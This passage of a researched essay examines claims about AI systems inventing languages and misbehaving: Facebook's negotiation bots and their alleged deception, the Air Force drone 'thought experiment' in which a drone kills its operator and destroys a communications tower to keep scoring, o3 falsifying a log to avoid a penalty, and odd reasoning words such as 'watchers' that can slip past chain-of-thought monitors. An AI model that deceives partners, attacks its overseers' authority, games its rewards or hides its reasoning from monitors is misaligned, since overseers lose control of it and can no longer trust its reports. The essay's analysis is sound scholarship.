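The linguist Mark Liberman wrote in Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017) that the transcript reminded him of what Google Translate produced when people fed it certain kinds of nonsense. Networks that generate text one word at a time can get stuck repeating a phrase, and the repetition may mean nothing. Liberman was willing to call the agents' system a "language" in the loose sense of "machine language", but thought there was too little information to tell whether it resembled a human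 language.

There is some evidence that the messages carried meaning. A spokesperson for Facebook's AI lab told LaFrance that conversations like this one sometimes still ended in successful negotiations. To succeed, both agents had to enter the same division, which is hard to do by blind guessing. Four books, two hats and a ball, for example, can be divided in 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 ways. But both agents could see the collection, and they might have fallen into a habit of dividing similar collections the same way regardless of the messages. "Sometimes" is too vague to distinguish a working code from such a habit. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), which used a similar game, self-interested agents did not appear to give their free-form messages any meaning.

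A proper test would need thousands of these conversations, along with the items and the final deals. A researcher could check whether the number of "i"s predicted how many items Bob received. A better test would be to delete one "i" from a message before Alice reads it and see whether Alice's final division changes. Anyone could try something similar by changing the released code so that both agents learn and the supervised updates stop, although the resulting agents might not drift in the same way.

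### Whether the agents learned to deceive

The researchers also wrote in the paper's introduction that the agents had "learnt to deceive" so as to get a better deal, although nobody had designed them to. They reported "numerous cases" in which an agent first showed interest in an item that was worthless to it and later gave the item up as if making a concession.

Their published example is the game with four books, two hats and a ball. The program valued only the hats. It first offered the person the ball in return for everything else, including the books. When the person refused, the program asked for just the hats, and the person accepted.

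Facebook's announcement describes this as a bargaining trick that people use regularly, but the program never said that it wanted the books. It made a demand that included them, and it had no reason to leave them out because its reward would have been 10 points either way. It could have asked for "everything else" simply because that phrase was common in the human conversations. The person came closer to lying by saying that the ball was "not going to give me anything" when it was worth 2 points to them, although they may have meant only that it was not enough.

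The planning step makes the claim more plausible, since the program compared ways the negotiation could go before it chose an opening. It could have picked the larger demand because simulated partners gave up more after a concession. But it ran only five simulations for each candidate message, and it predicted the partner's replies with its own network, which received the program's values but not the partner's. The paper states that deceit requires forming hypotheses about another agent's beliefs, but the researchers did not test whether the program did this.

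They interpreted another misleading habit differently. The program sometimes began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counteroffer, which frustrated the people it was negotiating with. The paper calls this a linguistic error and suggests that the program had learned from human conversations that people rarely keep bargaining after a message that starts this way. A similar explanation could account for the feigned interest. On a later slide, Lewis more cautiously described the models as "apparently deliberately deceptive."

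Some definitions of deception do not require intent. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of AI agents, counts an agent as deceptive if it systematically tries to make another agent believe something false. The 2017 results do not clearly meet this standard either, because "numerous cases" does not show how systematic the behavior was. The 2017 paper does not report how many conversations the researchers examined, how often the program had a chance to feign interest, or how often people and the imitation agent did the same thing. By comparison, *PieArena* (2026) measured lies per message. An agent that told one more lie per message than its opponent won about 3 percentage points more of the available value, though this correlation does not prove that the lies were responsible.

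Later writers have sometimes treated the examples as stronger evidence than they are. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of the subject, describes feigning interest as the system's "deceptive plan," although Lewis and colleagues had shown only behavior consistent with a plan. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play* found that training on the same game did not appear to teach its models negotiation tactics or high-level strategy. This does not refute the 2017 claim, because the models were different, but it shows that scores in this game can improve for more ordinary reasons, such as following the instructions better.

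Two experiments would help settle the question. The first would give the imitation agent and the trained agent identical values and count how often each asked for worthless items. If the trained agent asked for them much more often, imitation alone could not explain the habit. The second would replace the inflated opening with an honest request for the hats in a random half of the games. If people conceded just as much in those games, the feigned interest was not helping the program and probably was not a strategy.

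## News reports and corrections: the Facebook bots and the Air Force drone

Facebook's researchers had already changed the training to prevent the bots' odd language when they first wrote about it in June 2017. Reports that Facebook had shut the bots down became common only at the end of July. No known new event at the lab explains the delay, but the surviving articles show how the wording of the coverage changed between June and July.

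### From a training detail to a panic

Lewis and colleagues released their code on June 14. They mentioned the drift the same day, while explaining why they had frozen one of the two agents. Some journalists found the drift more interesting than the negotiating. Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) quotes Adrienne LaFrance's first article in The Atlantic, which described "a buried line" in Facebook's report as "a remarkable glimpse at the future of language."

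The Next Web's *Facebook's AI accidentally created its own language* (2017), dated June 19, described bots that had begun to "deviate from the scripted norms" and had created a language "without human input." The writer hedged this with "well, kinda" and called the language mostly gibberish. Both phrases later appeared in reports of the shutdown, although the bots never had a script, since they had learned by imitating people. The article is dated a day before LaFrance published the Bob and Alice transcript. The page now includes that transcript too, but the site has edited the article and may have added it after June 19.

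LaFrance explained in a second article, which Nextgov reprinted, that the researchers "had to tweak their model" to follow what the bots were saying. LaFrance also wrote that many readers had reacted to the first article with both wonder and trepidation. So some people were uneasy about the bots before anyone reported a shutdown.

On July 14, Fast Company's design site published an article by Mark Wilson. Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand. Should We Stop It?* (2017) preserves the article's headline and the short summary below it. The summary reported that Facebook's researchers had noticed their bots using a new language and ended, "Then they stopped it." Someone who read only the headline and summary could take "it" to mean the new language, the bots or the whole experiment. Wilson was clearer in the article itself, writing that Facebook had "opted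 to require its negotiation bots to speak in plain old English," according to BOOM.

The next day Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI threatened the existence of civilization. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called such talk irresponsible on July 24, and Musk replied on July 25 that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. An odd result from Facebook's own AI lab now looked like evidence in their public argument.

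The words "shut down" had appeared by July 28, when the engineering site EEJournal posted a summary of a Digital Journal article. Two versions of that summary survive. Both begin with the same two sentences, about an AI that had created its own language and a system of code words, but they give different reasons for the shutdown. In a copy on a blog, *Researchers @ Facebook shut down AI that invented its own language* (2017), the researchers acted "when they realized the AI was no longer using English." In EEJournal's version, they acted "as it prompted concerns we could lose control of AI," which makes a practical decision look like a fearful one and doesn't identify anyone who had the concerns. It is unclear which version came first.

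Other sites took the story from Digital Journal. Thubron's *Facebook shuts down AI system after it invents own language* suggested that the incident might support Musk's side of the argument, but its last sentence gave the ordinary reason, that the researchers wanted bots that could communicate with people. PC Gamer's *Facebook kills AI that invented its own language because English was slow* said that the AI had "grown fed up" with English and that its unintelligible phrases had "spooked" the researchers.

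BOOM traced another chain of copying. The Inquisitr published a version on July 29, Tech Times linked to it on July 30, and the Indian news agency IANS cited Tech Times. Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* cites Tech Times and reports that "things got out of hand" and that this forced Facebook to act. It also reuses The Next Web's phrases about scripted norms and human input. The article contradicts itself about the date, placing the discovery in June but the incident just days after the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg. Scroll.in's *Facebook shuts down AI systems after bots communicate in a language* also uses the phrase "got out of hand" and places the incident days after a warning from Musk.

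The most extreme report was *Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI* (Wehner, 2017), published by the technology site BGR. Wehner claimed that people had no idea what the messages meant, that the bots "fully understood each other," and that Facebook therefore had "no choice but to shut down the system." The article names no engineer who panicked and cites no source for the claim.

A copying error helps show where some of these writers got their material. Fast Company's text, as quoted by BOOM and Snopes, gives Bob's first line as "I can can I I everything else," with one more "can" than The Atlantic's transcript. Wehner and Scroll.in also have the extra word, so they probably took the quotation from Fast Company, directly or through another site. The Independent has The Atlantic's wording and also quotes a June blog post by the linguist Mark Liberman that contained the transcript.

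By July 31 writers were attributing the stronger wording to Fast Company itself. According to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook shuts down AI that made up its own stupid-sounding language* (2017), Fast Company had reported that Facebook "pulled the plug." Kevin Warwick, a robotics professor, told the British tabloid The Sun that similar behavior in military robots "could be lethal," and IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment after chatbots start speaking* repeated the remark. Warwick was talking about a hypothetical weapon, but his warning made Facebook's bots sound dangerous when it appeared next to an account of a shutdown.

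### Batra's reply and the corrections

Dhruv Batra, who co-wrote the paper, replied in a Facebook post on July 31. He called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and objected to reporters treating a change in an experiment's parameters as "unplugging" an AI. He also pointed out that researchers had for decades been publishing work on agents that invent their own languages. Quartz quoted the post at length the next day in *Facebook didn't kill its language-building AI because it was too smart*.

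Several news sites corrected the story within days. Gizmodo Australia compared its spread to a game of telephone. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* appeared that week, as did a BBC article that survives as Citi 97.3 FM's *The 'creepy Facebook AI' story that captivated the media* (2017). David Emery checked the claim for Snopes on August 1. Constantino's *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart* reported the views of the radio host Gregg Stebben. All of them rejected the idea that Facebook had acted out of fear, but they disagreed about what it had done.

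| Correction | Did Facebook shut anything down? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Gizmodo Australia | Yes, the conversation | The researchers wanted bots that could talk to people |
| The Register | No | They found and fixed a software bug |
| Citi 97.3 FM (BBC) | Yes, the system | It was doing something the team did not want to study |
| Quartz | It stopped work on one prototype and built another | The first bot did not communicate in English |
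| Constantino | Yes, the bots | They had failed at their task of negotiating |
| BOOM | No, it reprogrammed them | They had to speak English |
| Snopes | Some experiments, but not the project | The bots were not using English words as people do |

Much of the disagreement is about what "shut down" means. Wilson told BOOM that Facebook had reprogrammed the bots, then added, "Do you shut it down for a moment to do so? I mean, probably?" Mike Lewis, the paper's lead author, said more precisely in a statement to Snopes that the team had "stopped those experiments" in which the bots drifted from English, and that the project had continued. Lewis argued that if that counted as shutting down AI, every AI researcher does it whenever they stop a job on a machine.

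Some of the corrections introduced new mistakes. The Register's word "bug" suggests faulty code, but the drift came from how the researchers had set up the training. Rash (2017), in *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, wrote that the bots received points for efficiency, but they received points only for the deal. Constantino's explanation that the bots had failed to negotiate is the least convincing in the table. Some of these conversations did end in deals, according to Facebook, and Stebben had no part in the research.

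The Independent only partly corrected its article. The amended version opens with the words "Facebook abandoned an experiment" instead of the shutdown of two AIs, and a note at the end explains that the programs were not doing the work required and that nobody had been afraid of the results. The Independent kept "shut down" in the headline, which many more people would have seen than the note.

### Which claims survive

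The bots did drift from English, as the paper reported before the headlines appeared. Whether they invented a language depends on how loosely one uses the word. Lewis told Snopes that they had a simple language "in some sense." Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student working at OpenAI, told The Register that what agents produce in such experiments is "never language-like," because it lacks the syntax and grammar of a real language. Lewis and Lowe could both be right, since a crude signal for dividing up hats could count as a simple language in Lewis's sense without having syntax or grammar. On Language Log, Liberman suspected that the episode was "a sort of PR stunt built on an experimental accident" and offered to bet that nothing directly descended from it would exist in ten years.

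The claim of secrecy has much less support. The messages were hard to understand, but the researchers could read every word and compare it with the items and the final deal. The reward gave the bots no reason to hide anything from a human reader, and they had no human partner to exclude during these conversations. Facebook itself then announced the drift. Wehner was certain that the bots understood each other perfectly, and Snopes described their code words as "easily decipherable", but nobody had published a test of what the messages meant.

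Facebook did stop the experiment in the sense that it ended the training runs that produced the drift, but it did not end the research project. It also did not stop anything in response to the events of late July, because the paper released in June already included the fix.

The evidence that the researchers were not afraid comes almost entirely from people who worked for Facebook. Snopes relied on a statement from Lewis. BOOM emailed Batra but got no reply, and relied on his post and on Wilson, who had interviewed both researchers. Gizmodo and The Independent used a remark Lewis had made to Fast Company, that "our interest was having bots who could talk to people." Rash asked Facebook's press office, which replied that the invented language "wasn't what they set out to investigate" and was affecting the study. The Register interviewed outside experts, who could judge whether the result was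 alarming but not how the researchers had felt about it. None of these articles mentions the journalist seeing training logs or internal messages.

The statements are not fully independent either. Lewis told Snopes that changing an experiment's parameters was different from "shutting down AI," the same distinction Batra had drawn in the post. The overlap is unsurprising because they were colleagues answering the same accusation, but it means their statements don't count as two separate investigations.

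The best evidence predates the controversy. On June 14, before anyone had accused them of panicking, the researchers explained that they wanted agents that could negotiate with people, and they described the drift as a problem with one way of training them. They also published the code needed to start experimenting with such bots. A team that believed it had narrowly avoided losing control of an AI would probably not have released the program. The researchers may still have felt some unease in private, but no report contains any sign of it.

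The story returned in 2021, when USA Today checked it again and rated it "partly false." The label is fair but doesn't specify which part is false. Someone who already believed that the engineers had panicked could accept it and conclude that only the details were wrong. Rating each claim separately would be more useful. The drift happened, and the researchers stopped the runs in which it happened, but no one has shown that the bots were hiding anything, and there is no evidence that the engineers panicked.

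No study appears to have measured how many readers of the original headlines also saw a correction. The few available examples show that the original claim stayed in print, but they don't show how many people believed it. On August 2 IANS reported Batra's complaint, but the first sentence of its report, available as Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017), still described Facebook "shutting down one of its AI systems." Fox News has a copy of Wehner's article, dated September 26, almost two months after Batra's post, that still presents the story as alarming. In 2018 the scholarly paper *If software is narrative* opened with reports that the researchers "were forced to terminate an experiment." Measuring how many people believed the claim would require comparing the audiences for the headlines and the corrections, or asking people who remembered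 the story why they thought Facebook had stopped the bots.

### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on the future of air combat. According to the society's published summary, he described a simulated test of a drone that had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each attack. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying sites. When the operator told it not to attack, it killed the operator, who was preventing it from earning points. The trainers then penalized it for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to give it orders.

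The story was believable because a simple points system can reward the behavior it describes. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each of ten missile sites it destroys, and its operator forbids three of the attacks. The drone scores 70 if it obeys and 100 if it kills the operator and then destroys every site. If the trainers subtract 50 points for killing the operator, that plan scores 50, less than the drone gets for obeying. But it can still score 100 by destroying the communication tower and then every site, because the trainers penalized only one way of stopping the orders and gave the drone no reason to follow them.

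But the example works only if the simulation's designers represented the operator and the tower as objects the drone could attack, and let it fire without orders. If every shot needed the operator's approval, the drone could not score after killing the operator. The drone would also have to try attacking the operator during training, or be able to predict the result. In the society's summary of his account, Hamilton did not explain any of this.

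In early June, news sites reported that an AI drone had "killed" its operator in an Air Force simulation. Some headlines and social media posts were worded so that a hurried reader could miss the word "simulation" and think a person had died. An Air Force spokesperson told Insider that the service had not run any such simulation and that Hamilton's remarks seemed to have been taken out of context. On June 2 the society added a correction from Hamilton, who admitted he had misspoken. He said the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. The Air Force had never run it, he said, and would not need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

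"Misspoke" is a mild word for what the summary contains. It quotes Hamilton as saying that "we" trained the system, and he describes what it did next in the past tense, as if describing a real test. A speaker can slip into that style when telling a hypothetical story, and a listener who misses the introduction can't tell the difference. Edward Fredkin's question about the sunny tank pictures may have become a reported failure in much the same way, though that change would have taken years and no one recorded it. The drone story was reported as a real test after one talk, and Hamilton was available to correct it.

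The Facebook and drone stories describe a similar fault in training, in which designers reward a result but leave out something else they care about. The Facebook bots were not rewarded for using ordinary English, and the drone in the story was not rewarded for respecting its operator's authority. The Facebook case actually happened, and anyone can inspect the paper and the code. The drone story is only an argument about what could happen, so it provides no evidence of whether a trained system would behave this way, or how often.

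The mistakes also entered the two stories at different points. Facebook's researchers had published a fairly accurate account, and journalists made it more dramatic as they copied from one another. Any of them could have checked the word "panic" against the June announcement. In the drone story, the error was already in the society's summary, so a reporter who quoted it word for word would still have published something false. Reporters could have caught the error only by asking Hamilton or the Air Force.

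The drone correction therefore depends even more on official statements than the Facebook one does. The Air Force has an obvious interest in denying that its software attacked a simulated operator, and outsiders cannot search its classified tests. Hamilton's correction strengthens the denial because he had told the story himself, but he was also a serving officer whose employer had just publicly contradicted him. Still, no document, second witness or technical detail has ever supported the original version, and anyone who claims the test took place would need to produce at least one.

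## Experiments and later reports on AI systems departing from human language

Nobody published a test of whether Bob and Alice's messages meant anything, but researchers have run such tests on other programs. Some had developed working codes that outsiders could not read, while others produced messages that looked like a code but had no effect on the program receiving them.

### Codes that start from meaningless symbols

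Three months before the Facebook paper, *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017) described agents that learned to communicate without ever seeing human language. The agents moved around a flat simulated world with colored landmarks. Each had a private goal made up of an action (go somewhere, look somewhere or do nothing), a place, and the agent that should do it. One agent's goal might be for another agent to go to the green landmark, so it had to communicate this to the other agent. At each step, an agent could send one of 20 symbols, which had no meaning at the start.

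By the end of training, the agents had separate symbols for actions, landmark colors and other agents. The symbol for "go to" usually came first, because the listener could set off before it knew the exact destination. If there was only one landmark, the agents developed no symbol for it. On new tests in which the agents couldn't see each other, they scored −0.392 with symbols and −0.920 without them, where higher is better, so the symbols must have carried useful information.

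Mordatch and Abbeel added the English labels in the published conversations, such as "GOTO, GREEN", after working out how the agents used each symbol. They could do this because there were few symbols and they knew every agent's goal.

Dhruv Batra, who co-wrote the Facebook paper, also worked on a study of invented codes that came out the same month. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) used a guessing game with 64 objects, each with one of four colors, four shapes and four styles. An answerer saw the object, while a questioner knew only which two properties it had to report, such as color and shape. They exchanged symbols for two rounds, and then the questioner guessed the two properties. The researchers trained the pair on 80% of the objects and tested it on the rest.

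| Symbols for questioner and answerer | Answerer remembers the first round | Both properties right, training objects | Both properties right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 and 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 and 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 and 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

Random guessing would get both properties right about 6% of the time. With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object. This worked perfectly in training, but new objects had no assigned pair. With 12 symbols, the meaning of the answerer's second symbol depended on its first.

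The pair developed something like words only under the tightest limits. The symbol "1" then meant blue after a question about color and triangle after a question about shape, so they could often describe combinations they had never seen. A code can therefore succeed completely in training and still have none of the structure people expect of a language.

### Testing whether a message has any effect

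A pattern in AI agents' messages is easy to mistake for communication. Ryan Lowe, one of the experts The Register interviewed about the Facebook bots, later helped show how this happens. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), Lowe, Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each agent's score depended on both agents' choices. The agents saw the possible scores, exchanged messages and then chose at the same time.

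One agent's messages clearly predicted what it would do next. However, the researchers calculated that changing the message would have made almost no difference to the other agent's choice in 89.3% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

Their measure is the mutual information between the message *m* and the partner's action *a*:

Σ *p*(*a*, *m*) × log [*p*(*a*, *m*) / (*p*(*a*) × *p*(*m*))]

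If two messages are equally likely, and the partner chooses the left option 90% of the time after one and 10% after the other, the sum is about 0.53 bits, out of a possible 1. If it chooses left 60% of the time after either message, the sum is zero. The researchers calculate this within a single game, with everything else held fixed, so that they don't mistake a difference between games for an effect of the message.

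In another experiment, Lowe and colleagues replaced every message with a random one throughout training. Each agent's original messages still predicted its own actions just as well, although no other agent ever received them. This happened because one network chose both the action and the message. When the researchers used separate networks, the pattern almost disappeared.

Two surveys, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) and *Emergent Language* (2024), also treat a message's effect on the receiver as the important test. Deleting the messages is a less reliable test, because a network may fail on an unfamiliar blank input even if the messages were useless. A transcript alone, such as Bob and Alice's, cannot show whether either side was responding to the other.

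### Measuring drift away from English

The Facebook bots started from English, so their case differs from that of a code built out of meaningless symbols. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, found a way to measure this kind of drift away from a human language. One program translated French picture captions into English, and another translated that English into German. The researchers first trained each program separately on human translations. They then trained the two together, rewarding only the final German, and observed how the English in between changed.

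They scored both languages with BLEU, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one.

| Training | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| English writer frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Reward for German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Added reward for likely English | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Added rewards for likely English and for matching the picture | 26.24 | 27.86 |

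Rewarding the programs only for the German improved the translation but made the English incoherent. A caption about an old man in a black jacket became "a old teaching black watching on the table," followed by "table" several more times. The German program still wrote that an older man was looking at the table. In one run, the programs wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where a human had written "child," though nothing in their training data connected the two words.

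This was a real private code, at least for a few words, but it was inefficient. The programs produced better German when the researchers made them stay close to English. The messages had also become so long that the researchers had to cap their length. The program writing in English was not rewarded for ending a sentence, so it tended to repeat the same word. Alice's repeated "to me" could have a similar cause.

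To keep the English fluent, Lee and colleagues added a second term to the reward:

log *p*(German | English message) + β × log *p*(English message)

The second probability comes from a separate model of ordinary English, and β sets how much it counts. Using this model restores grammar but not necessarily meaning, because a fluent sentence can be about the wrong thing. The programs also began adding quotation marks, which are common in the text used to train some English models but rare in captions. Adding a reward for English that matched the picture brought the meaning closer to the original.

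*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) distinguishes structural drift, the loss of grammar, from other kinds of language drift. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), Lu, Singhal and colleagues list semantic drift, in which words change meaning, and functional drift, in which messages lead to unexpected actions. For example, an agent may agree to one trade and make another.

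Their remedy works in cycles. They copy a program and briefly train the copy, called the teacher, on the task. The teacher then writes a set of examples, and the original program, the student, learns to imitate them for a limited number of steps. The improved student is then copied to make the next teacher. In a short period of imitation, the student learns the teacher's regular habits more easily than its oddities, so it avoids much of the drift.

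On the same French, English and German task, ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. The new method raised the German score by 12.6 points without lowering the English one. Lu and colleagues also tried adding training on human examples, much as Facebook had done. Enough of this training stopped the drift, but at the highest setting the German score was 3.6 points lower than with the new method. When they stopped the cycles partway through and went back to ordinary training, the English began to deteriorate quickly. Even with the cycles, the program garbled rare words.

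### The "hidden vocabulary" of DALL-E 2

In 2022 researchers, rather than journalists, started a new secret-language story. OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2, often filled signs and speech bubbles with nonsense text. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, asked it for a picture of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, then entered some of the nonsense from the picture as new requests. "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. A longer phrase produced bugs, and joining the bird and bug phrases with "eating" sometimes produced birds eating bugs.

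*Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* is more cautious than its title suggests. Daras and Dimakis reported that the bug phrase worked only about half the time, that the method often failed, and that finding reliable phrases took a lot of experimentation. They didn't report how many phrases they had tried and discarded, so it is hard to know how many matches to expect by chance. The paper's web page is less cautious and refers to a "DALLE-2 language."

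Benjamin Hilton, a researcher who repeated some of the tests, was not convinced. According to Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand*, he got sea creatures and rocks when he added "3D render" to the bug phrase. Daras and Dimakis had also asked for two talking whales and found that the resulting nonsense text, used as a prompt, produced seafood. IFLScience's *Text to image AI has created its own secret language, researcher claims* reports that Hilton's version produced "Evve waeles," which looks like a misspelling of "whales." Hilton's best guess was that the findings were due to chance, but he conceded that the bird phrase returned birds every time.

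So at least one nonsense phrase had a stable effect, but that falls well short of a language. DALL-E 2 converts any request into a list of numbers and draws a picture from it, so every string of letters leads to some image. Daras and Dimakis themselves suspected that the numbers for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" happened to lie near those for "bird." Hilton suggested that the phrase resembles the Latin name of a species. Under either explanation, the program need not have assigned the phrase a meaning, and it was not exchanging messages with another program.

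DALL-E 2 also interpreted ordinary English differently from human readers, who normally give each word in a sentence one role. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, found that it often gave one word two roles. Given a noun with two meanings, it could draw both, and a word describing one object could change the appearance of another.

### GibberLink and Moltbook

In February 2025 a video spread online of two AI voice assistants discussing a hotel booking by phone. After identifying each other as machines, they switched from English to rapid beeps. Two programmers, Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko, had built the demonstration, called GibberLink, at a hackathon. They gave the assistants ggwave, an existing open-source program that turns text into sound, and instructed them to switch to it. Many people took the beeps for a private machine language, but the assistants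 had not developed a new code through training. The video displayed the messages in English, and anyone with ggwave could decode the beeps.

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, was harder to check. Some of its most widely shared posts seemed to show agents discussing how to talk without humans reading along, which is why Kahn compared it with the Facebook story. A post in plain English that proposes a secret language is not itself evidence that one exists, and the proposal might not have been the agent's own idea.

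People set up the agents on Moltbook. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes files in which owners write an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and compares the result to a programmable persona. Some owners give exact directions and others leave the agent a lot of freedom, so the files do not show whether the owner or the agent thought of any particular post.

It isn't certain that a program wrote every post. The busiest account in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) posted 6,384 times in 15 days, or about once every three and a half minutes, which suggests automation, but the researchers did not verify that all the accounts were non-human. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that one person may control several agents and that some posts may come from people imitating agents.

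*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tried to separate human influence from what agents did when left alone. Its main finding is that the dramatic posts, including claims of consciousness, new religions and manifestos against humanity, came "overwhelmingly" from agents with strong signs of direct human prompting. Agents running on their own seldom sought each other out, and 85.9% of their first contacts came from coming across new posts. The paper does not list plans for a private language among the dramatic posts, but such plans drew attention in the same way and may have had the same origin.

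### Odd words in the reasoning of newer models

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, provide better evidence of drift from human language. Developers train these models partly by rewarding correct answers, so the wording of the chain of thought can drift as the Facebook bots' messages did. Developers also read the chain of thought for signs that a model is cheating or planning to deceive them.

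In 2025 OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research studied the chain-of-thought reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that words such as "illusions," "marinade," "overshadow" and "vantage" appeared there far more often than in ordinary web text. Some unusual words had fairly stable meanings. "Watchers" often meant human overseers, and "fudge" tended to accompany rule-breaking. Others changed meaning from one use to the next or appeared in phrases that are hard to interpret, such as "disclaim illusions."

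The odd wording also appeared outside tests of deception. Commenters on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a 2026 LessWrong post, cite the study's figures for GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as on the web. Even at that ratio, the word may have been a small share of the text. If a word made up one in 20 million words of web text, 60,000 times that rate would be three in every thousand.

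Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya followed up in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog. They examined versions of o3 saved at different points in training, before any safety training. As training progressed, words such as "watchers," "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more common and more often referred to whoever might be grading or monitoring the model, rather than to something in the task. "Redwood," the name of an AI safety organization, appeared more often than "OpenAI" and became a loose term for tests, deception and safety in general.

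*RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Schoen, adds that the odd vocabulary grew faster on GPQA than on safety-related tasks and never settled into a stable dictionary. The vocabulary is therefore unlikely to have developed mainly to hide misbehavior. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* also counts against deliberate disguise, since a model that struggles to control its written reasoning would have trouble disguising it.

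Later OpenAI models show some of the same habits. According to the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also contain "marinade" and "illusions". GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from early 2026, mixed other languages into its reasoning. About 0.55% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its reasoning were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Apollo found that the non-Latin words often made sense in context and were more common when the reasoning got stuck in loops.

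Commenters disagree about whether training normally produces reasoning this strange. One who had read the reasoning of many companies' models thought that OpenAI's was by far the strangest, and that more capable models from other companies wrote nearly ordinary English. A commenter who had worked on the 2025 study replied that those companies may have trained their models to write readable reasoning, so their clean text is weak evidence of what would happen without that training. But training on how to reason does not always make the reasoning readable. In o3, repetitions like "disclaim disclaim illusions" seem to have come mostly from the safety training, which included examples of how to reason. Outsiders can't settle the question without records of how each company trained its models.

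### Whether the odd wording does anything

*The unintelligibility is ours* tested whether models develop a shorthand because it saves space, using DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model whose developers penalized long reasoning. In a puzzle about animals, the model shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs." But "Dog" is one token for the model, and "Dg" is two. A passage in this shorthand took 92 tokens, while the same passage with full words took 89.

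The post argues that the model was copying people's hurried notes. In one example from another discussion, a model wrote a Chinese phrase with a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, a mistake people make when typing by sound. These similarities to human writing are good evidence that the models in those examples were not using an efficient new language. Copying hurried notes doesn't explain o3's "marinade," though, because it doesn't resemble the notes people write.

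Some of o3's odd words probably have a use. "Watchers" works as an ordinary noun if it regularly means the people checking the model. A phrase repeated a dozen times probably has no use. In a discussion of *Towards a typology of strange LLM chains of thought*, one commenter expected a model to do worse without its odd words, "though not much worse."

Researchers could test whether the word "overshadow" matters or is just a habit by changing it and seeing what happens, as Lowe and colleagues did with messages. The 2025 study did this with the model's statements that it might be in a test, and found that written reasoning can affect what a model does. The model took more covert actions, such as lying or breaking rules, when the researchers removed those statements, and fewer when they added them.

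### What this means for people who check the reasoning

Someone who searches a model's reasoning for "grader" or "test" will miss a passage about "watchers," and so will an automated monitor that relies only on words' usual meanings. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual reading to find such terms because they look like normal English. A list of translations also goes out of date, because a word's meaning can change during training.

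Training a model to write clearly may not fix this. The translation experiment showed that rewarding fluent English can leave the meaning wrong, and fluent reasoning could mislead a reader more easily than obvious nonsense. Penalizing suspicious passages may also teach the model to leave them out while behaving as before.

In one test, OpenAI's o3 had the chance to falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between the end of the model's capabilities training and its release, the share of runs in which it reasoned about oversight or grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the share with misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about being watched. OpenAI cannot yet tell which happened. The written reasoning alone is not enough to decide, so OpenAI also relies on tests of behavior and reviews of the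 code its models write.

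## What the stories were used to argue

People have drawn very different conclusions from the tank story. Yudkowsky used it to argue that training examples do not determine which concept a machine learns. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus used it to argue that a network must resemble a person to generalize like one. Textbook writers have used it to argue that nobody can tell how a trained network works. The story can illustrate what could happen even if it is invented, but it has to be true to support a claim about how often such failures happen or how much harm they do.

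### Which concept the photos teach

Yudkowsky's argument survives without the story. Suppose each photo has only two features that matter, whether it contains a tank and whether the sky is cloudy. There are four possible kinds of photo, but the researchers in his version collected only two, tanks under cloud and empty forest in sunshine. Four rules fit those photos perfectly:

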